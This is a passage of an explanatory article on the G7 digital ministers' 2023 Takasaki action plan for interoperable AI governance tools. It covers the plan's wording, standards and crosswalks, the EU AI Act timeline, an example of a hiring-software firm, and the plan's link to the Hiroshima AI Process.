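# The G7 action plan on interoperable tools for trustworthy AI (Takasaki, 2023)

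## What the ministers agreed at Takasaki

The Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI is a one-page statement that the digital and technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) endorsed in Takasaki, Japan, on 30 April 2023. It is Annex 5 to the declaration they issued that day and has five numbered paragraphs. The ministers undertook, in rather soft language, to help different countries' rules, standards and checks on artificial intelligence work together, rather than to give their own countries the same rules.

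Suppose a firm sells one system for ranking job applicants in France, Canada and Japan. Although the model and most of the ways it can go wrong are the same in each country, the firm may have to assess the risks by three methods, write them up in three formats and satisfy three sets of auditors. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for common technical protocols on AI risk, likewise notes that regulatory philosophies diverge sharply while the systems they cover share largely similar architectures, data and risks. There is also a large body of voluntary guidance. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* cites datasets of more than 600 "soft law" programmes on AI (principles, codes and other norms without legal force) and over 1,400 AI-related standards. According to the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk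 management*, making frameworks interoperable should let firms spend less on compliance and governments less on enforcement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich market economies, does much of the G7's analytical work on AI.

### How the G7 came to the subject

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes it as an informal forum without an administrative apparatus of its own. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it sets the priorities. G7 decisions have no legal force, so no court can hold a member to Annex 5. The decisions still carry political weight because of the members' size and because other countries and international organisations look to them.

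Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, as it had in 2016, when it first put AI before the group's ministers. At a meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, circulated eight principles for AI research and development. *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists them as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Takaichi wanted a "non-regulatory and non-binding" international framework, and the participating countries agreed, according to a later presentation by a ministry official, Tsuchiya (2018). In The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016), however, Takaichi reports only general support for further discussion.

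At Takasaki the ministers linked that discussion to the OECD AI Principles of May 2019, which are also non-binding and on which the action plan is based. The OECD (2024) describes a Recommendation with five values-based principles, five recommendations for national policy and international co-operation, and a shared understanding of terms such as "AI system". In 2020 the G7 supported the launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), in which academics and other experts run practical research projects.

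The heads of government had addressed AI less consistently. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counted 24 AI commitments at the leaders' 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, but only two over the next four years.

Meanwhile, some members had moved from principles to legislation. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Hiroki Habuka contrasts the EU and Canada, which were preparing comprehensive and binding rules, with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which used guidance for particular sectors. This division was visible in the week of the meeting. EU lawmakers reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft of their AI Act on the Thursday, and on the Friday Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said he hoped for "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers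 say* (2023), a Reuters dispatch from Takasaki published in The Jakarta Post, reports both events.

Nishimura chaired the meeting on 29 and 30 April with Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, and Takeaki Matsumoto, the minister for internal affairs and communications. In *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023), Nishimura's ministry, METI, names other participants, including Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president of the European Commission, and Nathaniel Fick, the US State Department's ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy. India, Indonesia and Ukraine attended as guests, as did the OECD, the World Bank, the United Nations, its telecommunication agency the ITU, and an economic research institute for South-East and East Asia. AI was one of six subjects on the agenda.

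### What "interoperability" and "tools" mean

Neither the declaration nor the annex defines interoperability, and people use the word in several senses. CEIMIA's *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a policy brief from a Montreal centre of AI expertise, distinguishes the technical sense (AI systems and networks functioning together) from the regulatory sense (the consistency and overlap of rules across jurisdictions and sectors). The Takasaki text concerns rules and checks, so the regulatory sense applies. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment* (2024), from a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, offers a usable test, which is whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with others. On that test, interoperability means that different jurisdictions' rules and tools work together, so that work a firm has done under one can be used under another.

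Harmonisation goes further than interoperability and makes the rules the same, so France, Canada and Japan would all require an identical assessment of the hiring software. Mutual recognition leaves the rules different, but Japan would legally accept a certificate issued by a French body under French rules as sufficient for the Japanese market. With interoperability alone, the firm might still need a separate approval in each country, but it could reuse its risk assessment and test results.

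Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, said in *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* that the OECD aims for compatibility between legal frameworks, not full harmonisation. Other sources draw this distinction less clearly. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) denies that interoperability means identical rules everywhere but, in the same sentence, equates it with "mutual recognition and harmonization". The G7 ministers promised only interoperability, which is a weaker commitment than either mutual recognition or harmonisation.

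The ministers of the G7 (2023) do define the other key word, "tools". Paragraph 43 of their declaration describes tools for trustworthy AI as "regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques". Assurance means checking and showing that a system meets stated requirements, for example through an audit. The ministers add that such tools can make it possible to assess different AI systems in comparable ways. The definition of tools is broad enough to cover both statutes and voluntary checklists, so making tools interoperable could in principle mean connecting the EU's AI Act to a Japanese guideline.

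That breadth may explain why the plan goes by several names. The Japanese version, a provisional translation, is titled *AI ガバナンスの相互運用性を促進等するためのアクションプラン*, roughly "action plan for promoting, and so forth, the interoperability of AI governance", and does not mention tools. *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, an English white-paper chapter from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, likewise uses "Global Interoperability of AI Governance", while METI uses "tools for AI governance". The Japanese title suggests a plan for linking whole regimes, while wording that mentions tools suggests a plan closer to audits and standards. The text supports either reading, since it refers to "tools" in some places and "governance frameworks" in others.

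In paragraph 48 of the declaration, the ministers endorse the plan and give it a second purpose, "cooperating to anticipate and prepare for upcoming AI opportunities and challenges", which does not appear in the heading of Annex 5. The "and so forth" in the Japanese title probably refers to this second purpose.

In paragraph 43, the ministers also recognise that "approaches and policy instruments" for reaching the common goal of trustworthy AI may vary across the G7. This made agreement possible, because each member could choose its own means. In paragraph 46, they add that AI rules should fit the context in which people use a system, including its geographic, sectoral, cultural and ethical aspects, which is an argument against uniform rules.

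The ministers agreed in paragraph 45 that AI policy should be human-centric, forward-looking and "risk-based", and Reuters put "risk-based" in its headline. Habuka is rightly wary of the term in a CSIS commentary. In the EU's AI Act, "risk-based" means sorting systems by use into four classes of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. In the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, it means estimating the likelihood and size of the harms from each system. Two governments can therefore both commit to risk-based regulation and still require quite different work from the same firm, which is the difficulty the action plan was meant to ease.

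### The five paragraphs

A G7 text has no legal force, so much depends on its verbs. Researchers at the University of Toronto, who have tracked since 1996 whether G7 members keep their summit promises, use the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) to decide what counts as a promise. In the manual, "commit", "agree", "seek" and "intend to" mark a commitment, "support", "promote" and "encourage" do so only sometimes, and "welcome" never does. Annex 5 prominently uses "resolve", which in ordinary English means to decide, and "endeavor", which means only to try, but neither is on the manual's list.

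In paragraph 1 of the annex, the G7 ministers "resolve to support" the role of interoperable tools in promoting human-centric and trustworthy AI, and they recognise that such tools help build trust and leave room for innovation. "Resolve" is a firm verb, but the paragraph commits the ministers to nothing that anyone could check. The Toronto researchers do not count statements of support for "the role of" an institution, and the same reasoning fits support for the role of a tool, so paragraph 1 is best read as a preamble.

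Paragraph 2, on international technical standards, has the most definite content. The ministers resolve to raise stakeholders' awareness of work on these standards, build their ability to take part in it, and encourage adoption of the results. Standards development organisations (SDOs), such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), do this work. Governments do not run these bodies, and in the declaration the ministers say they want the process to be "private sector-led". They do not say whether they would encourage companies or their own regulators to adopt the standards. Paragraph 44 of the declaration has stronger wording on participation than the plan does. There the ministers are "committed to supporting" stakeholders from all sectors in SDOs, with special emphasis on small firms, start-ups, academia and wider society.

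Industry had asked for much of this. Five days before the declaration, the technology associations of the G7 countries published their requests in DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech7 Joint Statement* (2023). These included respect for industry-led standardisation, especially through ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, which the ministers granted. The associations also wanted GPAI to work on a shared terminology and taxonomy for trustworthy AI and risk management, and they supported cross-border "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms could test AI systems under the supervision of several regulators at once. Neither idea appears in the declaration or the annex, though both would have directly affected interoperability.

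The one event in the plan comes in paragraph 3. The ministers "endeavor to promote dialogue" through a G7 workshop or roundtable that would bring together experts and innovators from the member countries. They set it four topics:

- the challenges and opportunities in adopting trustworthy AI systems;
- ways to support small firms, start-ups and others that operate internationally;
- cross-border collaboration on developing and deploying trustworthy AI;
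- the benefits of regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, international standards and certification schemes.

The ministers also name the tools they want discussed: risk assessment and management frameworks, auditing and "potential" certification schemes. The word "potential" shows how early this work was. The ministers agree only to try to promote a discussion. The plan gives no date or host for it and leaves open whether it would be a workshop or a roundtable.

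In the first of paragraph 4's two sentences, the ministers "welcome" collaboration with international organisations and initiatives, including the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, on metrics and tools that would foster interoperability across governance frameworks. In the second, they "intend to strengthen" co-operation, within the G7 and in forums such as the OECD, on future needs that AI will create, including generative AI. Only the second is a commitment by the Toronto rules. The first is the sentence closest to the plan's title, since it concerns building the shared tools, but in it the ministers only express approval and leave the work to the organisations.

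In paragraph 5, the ministers "seek to enhance engagement" with developing and emerging economies so that these countries adopt and implement the OECD AI Principles, and they "welcome" collective efforts towards interoperability around the world. The G7 Research Group in Toronto counts "seek" as a commitment, although the word sounds weak. But the G7 commits only to the engagement, and governments outside the group would have to adopt and implement the principles. India and Indonesia attended the meeting as guests, but the experts for the workshop in paragraph 3 were to come from G7 members.

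### What the plan leaves out

The Toronto researchers also look for "compliance catalysts", features of a text that guide its signatories towards keeping their promises. Annex 5 has few. It names organisations to work with, but it provides no money and sets no deadline or target by which to measure success. No member, ministry or working group is in charge of it, and the ministers do not promise to report on progress or schedule a review for a later meeting.

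The effect of such features and firm verbs is less certain than the Global Governance Program suggests. Its researchers found that members' compliance with the 1996 summit averaged 78% for 12 strongly worded commitments and 60% for nine weakly worded ones. For the 2025 summit they report a much wider gap, 78% against 35%, but only after halving the scores of the weakly worded commitments as a penalty for low ambition. Without the penalty, the lower figure is about 70% and most of the gap disappears. G7 members also tend to keep their commitments on AI. Kirton gives an average compliance of 92% for leaders' commitments on the subject, though from only four assessments. Members can therefore keep a softly worded promise, but the greater difficulty with Annex 5 is that they could keep nearly all of it by doing very little.

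The ministers were more definite about data and digital competition than about the AI workshop. In the data section of the G7 declaration, they "commit" to putting "data free flow with trust" into practice, a Japanese idea for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. To do this, they endorse a new standing body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership. They aim to launch it "in the coming months", say they will convene meetings about its work, and promise to report on outcomes and next steps to later meetings of G7 leaders and ministers. On digital competition, they scheduled a summit of regulators and policymakers for autumn 2023 and planned a contact group of competition authorities. They did not set a season for the AI workshop or plan a similar group for AI.

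Part of the difference is that the data initiative was older, while the ministers were writing their first plan on AI tools. Japan had launched the data initiative in 2019, and the G7 had already produced a roadmap for it in 2021 and an action plan in 2022. It took four years to get from the idea to an institution, and a few days before Takasaki, industry associations were still complaining in the DIGITALEUROPE statement of "few concrete results".

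The more serious gap is substantive. As the CSIS commentary points out, the G7 texts do not address the link between standards and regulation. A firm can fully follow an international standard and still fail to satisfy a national law that does not refer to it. The ministers resolved to encourage the use of standards, but no member committed to accepting conformity with a standard as evidence of compliance with its own rules.

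## How different countries' AI tools can be connected

In Annex 5, the ministers named the tools they wanted to make interoperable, but they did not explain how to connect them. There are broadly three ways to do this. Countries can rely on the same international standards. Officials or companies can draw up a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. One country can also accept another's audits and certificates, but this requires a legal agreement that the plan does not provide.

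### Shared standards

Most international standards on AI come from SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Their experts draft standards in working groups, and the national bodies comment and vote on them. A draft passes its main ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

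AI standards vary a good deal. Hiroki Habuka's commentary for CSIS mentions one on measuring how well a machine-learning model classifies things and another on the architecture of big-data systems. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, to AI. According to the OECD's policy database, it does so clause by clause and adds lists of common objectives and sources of risk.

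The most important standard for certification is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor checks these and certifies the organisation, not its products. If a maker of hiring software is certified, this shows that it has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it, but not that the software ranks men and women fairly.

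In most countries, firms follow such standards voluntarily and gain no legal protection by doing so. The EU, however, gives some standards legal effect. The European Commission first asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on particular requirements of the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts it, and the national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". A firm that conforms to it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat its system as meeting the corresponding requirements unless they have evidence to the contrary. A firm may ignore the standard, but then it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

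This work is badly late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The missing standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that had the Council's final approval by the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products with their own safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

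EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. It is the first standard in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when its reference appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A firm that conforms to it therefore still has to show separately that its data, its documentation and the accuracy of its system meet the other articles. In October, the remaining standards for high-risk systems were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In late November, the EU's ombudswoman,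 Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

EN 18286 is also a European text. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith calls it "home-grown", in contrast to another draft that JTC 21 shares with ISO and IEC. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate probably already has many of the necessary procedures. But the certificate gives the firm no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not listed that standard.

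Habuka's complaint that the G7 texts do not link standards to law applies most clearly here. The EU has since linked its law to a standard, but one of its own. Benjamin Faveri and colleagues report in the CEIMIA brief that co-operation between European and international standards bodies is weakening. If they are right, there will be more cases like this one.

### Matching one framework to another

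Mapping is quicker than standard-setting because it leaves every framework as it is. In *Common guideposts*, the OECD compared risk-management frameworks by the four steps it had set out in *Advancing accountability in AI*. Terms differ between frameworks, and the glossary to the OECD's 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* helps to match them.

| OECD step | What the firm does | NIST framework | ISO 31000 |
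|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Sets out the system's context, the people involved and the criteria for judging risk | Map | Scope, context, criteria |
| Assess | Identifies possible harms and estimates their likelihood and severity | Measure | Risk assessment |
| Treat | Stops, prevents or reduces harms in proportion to the risk | Manage | Risk treatment |
| Govern | Monitors and reviews the process and builds it into the organisation | Govern | Monitoring and review, among others |

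The guideposts paper mainly found that all the frameworks the OECD analysed follow a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent process. This helps a firm that wants to organise its work only once. But the finding is rather general, since two frameworks can share four steps and still direct a firm to look for different things.

The glossary records some of these differences. The EU Act counts only harm as risk, while NIST and ISO 31000 also count positive effects, so a risk can be an opportunity. The OECD's guidelines for multinational firms extend to harms connected with a firm's business partners. A hiring software company following those guidelines would have to ask, for example, about working conditions at the company that labelled its training data.

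For each step of due diligence, the OECD guidance also has a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The table for the first step, on policies and management systems, covers 18 frameworks. Its entries include Articles 9 and 17 of the EU Act, the Govern function in NIST's framework and the part of Japan's guidelines on building AI governance. The OECD warns that the table "is not an equivalency framework", because the expectations behind the matching entries may differ in scope and nature.

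Governments have gone into finer detail. In 2024 Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST compared the NIST AI Risk Management Framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, both of them voluntary. They published a crosswalk of terms in April and one of concepts in September. The second, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, covers 39 topics, and two of its rows look like this in shortened form:

| Topic | NIST framework | Japanese guidelines | Comment |
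|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | Govern 1.2, 4.3; Map 1.1, 3.2; Measure 1.1, 2.11, 4.2, 4.3 | Part 2: C.1, C.3, C.7, D.XI, E.3; 23 appendix entries | No differences noted |
| Decommissioning | Govern 1.7; Manage 2.4 | Two entries in Appendix 5 | NIST stresses safe shutdown and who is responsible for it; Japan stresses informing stakeholders afterwards |

A firm that has tested its software for bias under NIST's Measure 2.11 can use the first row to find the Japanese provisions on the same subject. It can see from the second row that a shutdown plan written for NIST probably needs an added notice to customers.

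The table of concepts has the comment "No differences noted" for 33 of the 39 topics. A footnote explains that the comment refers only to major conceptual differences, so smaller ones may exist. The companion table of terms, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, shows why this caution is needed. NIST defines privacy and explainability and the Japanese guidelines define neither, yet the table of concepts notes no difference on either topic. On fairness, NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias. The Japanese guidelines do not use these categories, and under them firms should judge whether unavoidable biases are acceptable. The table of concepts is therefore reliable for finding where to look in the other document, but much less so for judging whether the same evidence will satisfy both.

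Items also seldom match one to one. In the NIST (2023) crosswalk with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, a single NIST item on company policies corresponds to entries under nine headings, from transparency to data governance. The tables also go out of date. NIST's first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, from January 2023, used a draft of that standard, and a revised version replaced it only in August 2025, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. NIST also hosts tables from outside contributors there, including one from Microsoft on ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST says that hosting a table implies neither endorsement nor full coverage.

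### Certificates that count abroad

A firm with a good crosswalk still has to satisfy each authority separately. Mutual recognition removes that need, but two governments must first agree which products and laws to cover and which testing bodies to trust. The EU has had such agreements with the United States since 1998 and with Japan since 2002, but they apply to listed sectors such as telecommunications equipment, and AI systems are not among them. Article 39 of the AI Act allows a foreign body to assess AI systems for the EU market if its country has concluded an agreement with the Union.

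Annex 5 is no such agreement, but a weaker, private form of recognition exists. The accreditation bodies that supervise auditors have arrangements to accept one another's work, so a customer in Lyon may well accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Osaka, but the certificate does not oblige any French authority to act. In the CEIMIA brief, Faveri and colleagues' roadmap for standards bodies nevertheless treats certification and assurance as the "unifying layer" between regimes.

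### A CV-screening system in three markets

Suppose an American firm sells software for sorting job applications. It has assessed the risks using NIST's method, kept its test results and technical documents, and obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It now wants to sell in Japan and the EU as well as at home.

In the United States, the NIST assessment is voluntary, and CEIMIA found no federal law on AI systems of this sort as of October 2025. But New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Colorado has also passed a law requiring "reasonable care" against discrimination, and a task force was still helping to revise it in late 2025. So the firm may need more than its NIST assessment even before it exports anything.

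Japan's AI guidance poses little difficulty for the firm because the guidelines are voluntary and the crosswalk already exists. The firm can keep its assessment and test results, add references to the Japanese provisions, and fill the gaps shown in the two tables. Japanese employment and personal data laws still apply.

Habuka's other objection, about the two meanings of "risk-based", applies to the firm in the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, even if the firm's NIST assessment found the risk to be low. The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, as CV-ranking software generally does.

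Once the software is classed as high-risk, however, the two approaches are much more similar. According to the OECD glossary, the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 requires the provider to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. The provider can therefore reuse much of the NIST assessment. Habuka's objection is strong on how the law classifies a system, but weaker on the work required after classification.

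| What the firm already has | Use in Japan | Use in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| NIST risk assessment | Reusable with the crosswalk | A starting point for Article 9; cannot change the risk class |
| Test results, including a New York bias audit | Reusable as evidence | Reusable as evidence if the data suit European applicants |
| Technical documents | Reusable, with more information for stakeholders | Reusable content, but the Act prescribes what the file must contain |
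| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence of good practice | Helps with quality management; no presumption of conformity |

From 2 December 2027 the firm will have several duties in the EU that none of these papers discharges:

- It must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and check that its training and test data are suitable.
- It must design the system to keep logs and to allow human oversight, and give employers instructions for use.
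- It must run a quality management system that satisfies Article 17. Conforming to EN 18286 gives it the presumption on this point.
- It must carry out a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.
- It must appoint a representative in the EU, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

Providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside certifier. Mutual recognition of certificates, the most ambitious of the three methods, would therefore save this firm very little. The firm would benefit most from European acceptance of international standards, or at least from a dependable table showing which clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 already meet which clauses of EN 18286.

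Rules don't have to be identical before tools can connect. Faveri and colleagues compare this to the shipping container. Containers have standard dimensions and fittings, so a crane in any port can lift them, while customs officers in each port apply national law to the contents. For AI, the counterpart might be a common format for test results and technical documents, which each regulator would judge by its own rules. This is a fair reply to the objection about "risk-based", since the firm above can reuse its evidence in the EU even though it cannot choose its risk class. It is a weaker reply to the objection about law, because somebody still has to decide that the common format is acceptable, and the G7 members did not commit to deciding this.

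### What began before Takasaki

Much of this work was under way before the ministers met. In slides from March 2022, the OECD listed a risk assessment framework "to facilitate global interoperability" among the next tasks and named the EU, the United States and ISO as sources (OECD, 2022). NIST released its first crosswalks, to the draft of ISO/IEC 23894 and to the OECD AI Principles and the proposed EU AI Act, in January 2023. The Singapore table came out of a partnership between Singapore and the United States, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* notes. The European standards follow from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021.

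The plan may have helped later efforts. The guideposts paper, published later in 2023, is the sort of work the ministers had welcomed in paragraph 4, though by then the OECD had been planning it for over a year. The expert group behind it listed five steps on its OECD page: mapping the frameworks, comparing their terms, turning the results into advice on due diligence, studying certification schemes, and building an online tool for comparing frameworks. The guideposts and the 2026 guidance deal with the first three. The OECD's later page on the group, *AI Risk & Accountability*, mentions neither the certification study nor the online tool.

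The crosswalk between NIST and Japan is the best candidate for a direct effect of the action plan. It connects the guidance of two G7 members and came about a year after the meeting. The only evidence of a link is the timing, since neither of the crosswalk's two tables refers to the action plan. The OECD's and NIST's accounts of this work don't mention the workshop or roundtable in paragraph 3, and it is unclear whether it took place.

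## How the Takasaki meeting led to the Hiroshima AI Process

Twenty days after the ministers endorsed the action plan, the G7 leaders told them to hold talks on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. These talks became the Hiroshima AI Process, and by December they had led to a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. The process grew mainly out of paragraph 47 of the Takasaki declaration rather than the action plan, even though the same group of ministers endorsed the plan and ran the process. Paragraph 47 is about generative AI and mentions neither the plan nor interoperability.

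### Two accounts by Japanese officials

In July 2023, Nobuhisa Nishigata described the sequence of events to the AI policy network of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum (IGF, *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Meeting IV Summary Report*, 2023). Nishigata was a director at Japan's communications ministry and had earlier worked on the AI Principles at the OECD. In *Greetings from Hosting Government*, he explains that the G7 working group had focused on interoperability, and that ministers agreed on Annex 5 as a result. The ministers also discussed generative AI and summarised that discussion in paragraph 47. Their discussion on AI "was escalated to the leaders", who set up the Hiroshima AI Process to take the subject of generative AI further.

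"Discussion on AI" could cover both subjects, but the purpose Nishigata gives for the Hiroshima AI Process matches only paragraph 47. Afterwards, audience members asked how to define interoperability, which the ministers had not defined.

Yoichi Iida, an assistant vice-minister, gave a fuller account at the IGF's annual meeting in Kyoto that October, recorded in the raw captions of IGF's *Multistakeholoder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023). Japan originally wanted all G7 members to share one policy direction, and in the preparatory talks Iida encouraged the Europeans to accept the importance of a free environment for innovation under non-binding rules. That was difficult while the EU was still debating a binding law, so the group settled on interoperability between the different frameworks, which allowed each side to keep its approach.

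Generative AI then became an urgent subject in March or April, too late for officials to reach an agreement before the ministers met. According to Iida, the ministers therefore decided to continue the discussion after Takasaki and beyond the leaders' summit in May. On this account, the action plan was the compromise that ended the earlier negotiation, and the Hiroshima process continued the discussion of generative AI, which had barely begun. Both accounts come from the government that held the presidency, and a European official might describe the earlier negotiation differently. However, the texts support both accounts of how the process began.

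### From paragraph 47 to paragraph 38

In paragraph 47 of their declaration, the G7 ministers recognise a need to take stock of generative AI "in the near term" and "plan to convene" further G7 discussions on it. They name five possible topics, and suggest that the OECD analyse the effects of policy and that GPAI run practical projects. Near the end, they encourage the G7 leaders to "take note" of their discussions.

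The leaders did rather more. In paragraph 38 of the Hiroshima communiqué of 20 May, the leaders of the G7 (2023) want to take stock "immediately". They "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group, in co-operation with the OECD and GPAI. They then list the topics that the discussions could include, and these are almost the same as at Takasaki:

| Ministers, paragraph 47 | Leaders, paragraph 38 |
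|---|---|
| Governance | Governance |
| Safeguarding intellectual property, including copyright | The same |
| Promoting transparency | The same |
| Disinformation, "including foreign information manipulation" | Foreign information manipulation, "including disinformation" |
| Using the technologies responsibly | The same |

Only the fourth topic differs. Read literally, the leaders' version leaves out domestic disinformation, but both lists only give topics that the talks "could include". The division of work between the OECD and GPAI is also the same. The two texts share so much wording that whoever drafted this part of the communiqué almost certainly started from paragraph 47.

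The leaders also set a deadline, though its meaning is unclear. The English text calls for a process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". In the provisional Japanese translation, the ministers are to create the process within the year, so a first meeting in December would have been enough. *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), from Japan's Cabinet Office, reproduces that translation but also summarises the leaders' session on 19 May. According to that summary, the ministers are to discuss the subject quickly and report results within the year. The ministers worked to this stricter deadline. Iida dates the launch to the end of May and mentions dozens of online working-group meetings from June onwards.

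After the list of topics, the leaders "welcome" the action plan in a separate sentence. They do not ask the new working group to carry it out or otherwise connect it to the Hiroshima AI Process.

The action plan and the Hiroshima AI Process are better described as two results of the same meeting, although there is some evidence that the plan led to the process. In paragraph 4 of the annex, the G7 ministers said that they intended to strengthen co-operation on future needs arising from AI, "including generative AI". The process was co-operation of that kind, but paragraph 4 states only a general intention. The leaders took the planned discussions, the topics and the division of work from paragraph 47.

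### What the leaders changed

In the preamble to their communiqué, the leaders promise to advance international discussions on AI governance and interoperability, and in paragraph 38 they repeat the ministers' main sentence on interoperability nearly word for word. They leave out the ministers' explanation of what tools for trustworthy AI are. They also leave out the ministers' praise for the OECD's work on mapping the similarities and differences between frameworks, which was the most practical work towards interoperability that the ministers had mentioned.

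The most interesting changes are about standards. At Takasaki, the ministers encouraged the development and adoption of international standards through "private sector-led multistakeholder processes". The leaders repeated this but dropped "private sector-led". They also added a commitment to involve a range of stakeholders in writing AI standards, in a way that is "respectful of legally binding frameworks".

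Neither the G7 nor the two Japanese officials explain these changes. The EU or its member states plausibly wanted them. "Private sector-led" describes the European system poorly, because the Commission has control over standards for the AI Act. A reference to binding frameworks would also have protected a law that the EU had not yet passed. This explanation fits Iida's account of the earlier talks, but it is a guess. The leaders also removed "like-minded" from the phrase "like-minded approaches and policy instruments", which may have been just editing.

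The new sentence keeps standards from overriding the law but gives them no legal effect, so it does not settle the CSIS commentary's objection about the link between standards and regulation.

The leaders "welcome" the AI plan, a weaker verb than "endorse", which they use in paragraph 39 for the ministers' annex on cross-border data flows and the new body that goes with it. They also tell ministers to deliver "substantive outcomes" on data and report back, but they attach no instruction to the AI plan. "Welcome" was not necessarily a snub, since the leaders also welcomed a plan on critical minerals from their environment ministers, though they instructed those ministers in the same sentence to implement it.

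No source explains the difference. The data annex may have needed firmer backing because it created an institution, whereas the AI plan created nothing that needed the leaders' approval. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida promised a Japanese contribution to the institution at the session on 19 May.

### The September statement

The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) met online on 7 September to approve the first results, including a stocktaking report that the OECD had compiled over the summer. The report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, presents G7 members' answers to a questionnaire and describes them as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. The benefits they hoped for included gains in productivity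 and health care.

This was the stocktaking that paragraph 47 had called for. The ministers then promised a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI and set out ten draft principles for them. The promise went further than paragraph 47 or the communiqué. The leaders had asked only for discussions, and the Takasaki text on AI had mentioned companies mainly as participants in standard-setting.

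Iida told the Kyoto audience that the working group started with developers because it regarded the development stage as the most urgent. It planned to turn to the firms and people who deploy and use AI in the second half of its work. In their statement, the ministers point to the rapid improvement of the technology.

They say they are building on the April meeting and reaffirm their commitment to "interoperable tools for trustworthy AI", a phrase that also opens the action plan, but they do not name the plan. They also let each jurisdiction apply the principles in its own way, through law, voluntary commitments or both, which continues the Takasaki compromise between the EU and the members that preferred guidance.

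In the section on joint projects, the ministers name the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO as possible partners. Paragraph 4 of Annex 5 names the same three organisations, whereas paragraph 47 and the leaders' instruction mention only the OECD and GPAI. This is a small trace of the annex, although UNESCO, which had its own recommendation on AI ethics, was an obvious partner anyway. The purpose of the work had changed. In the annex, the three organisations were to help develop metrics and tools to make frameworks interoperable. The main example in September is research on detecting disinformation made with AI, and the ministers also welcome a "Global Challenge" on trust in the age of generative AI.

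### The October principles and code of conduct

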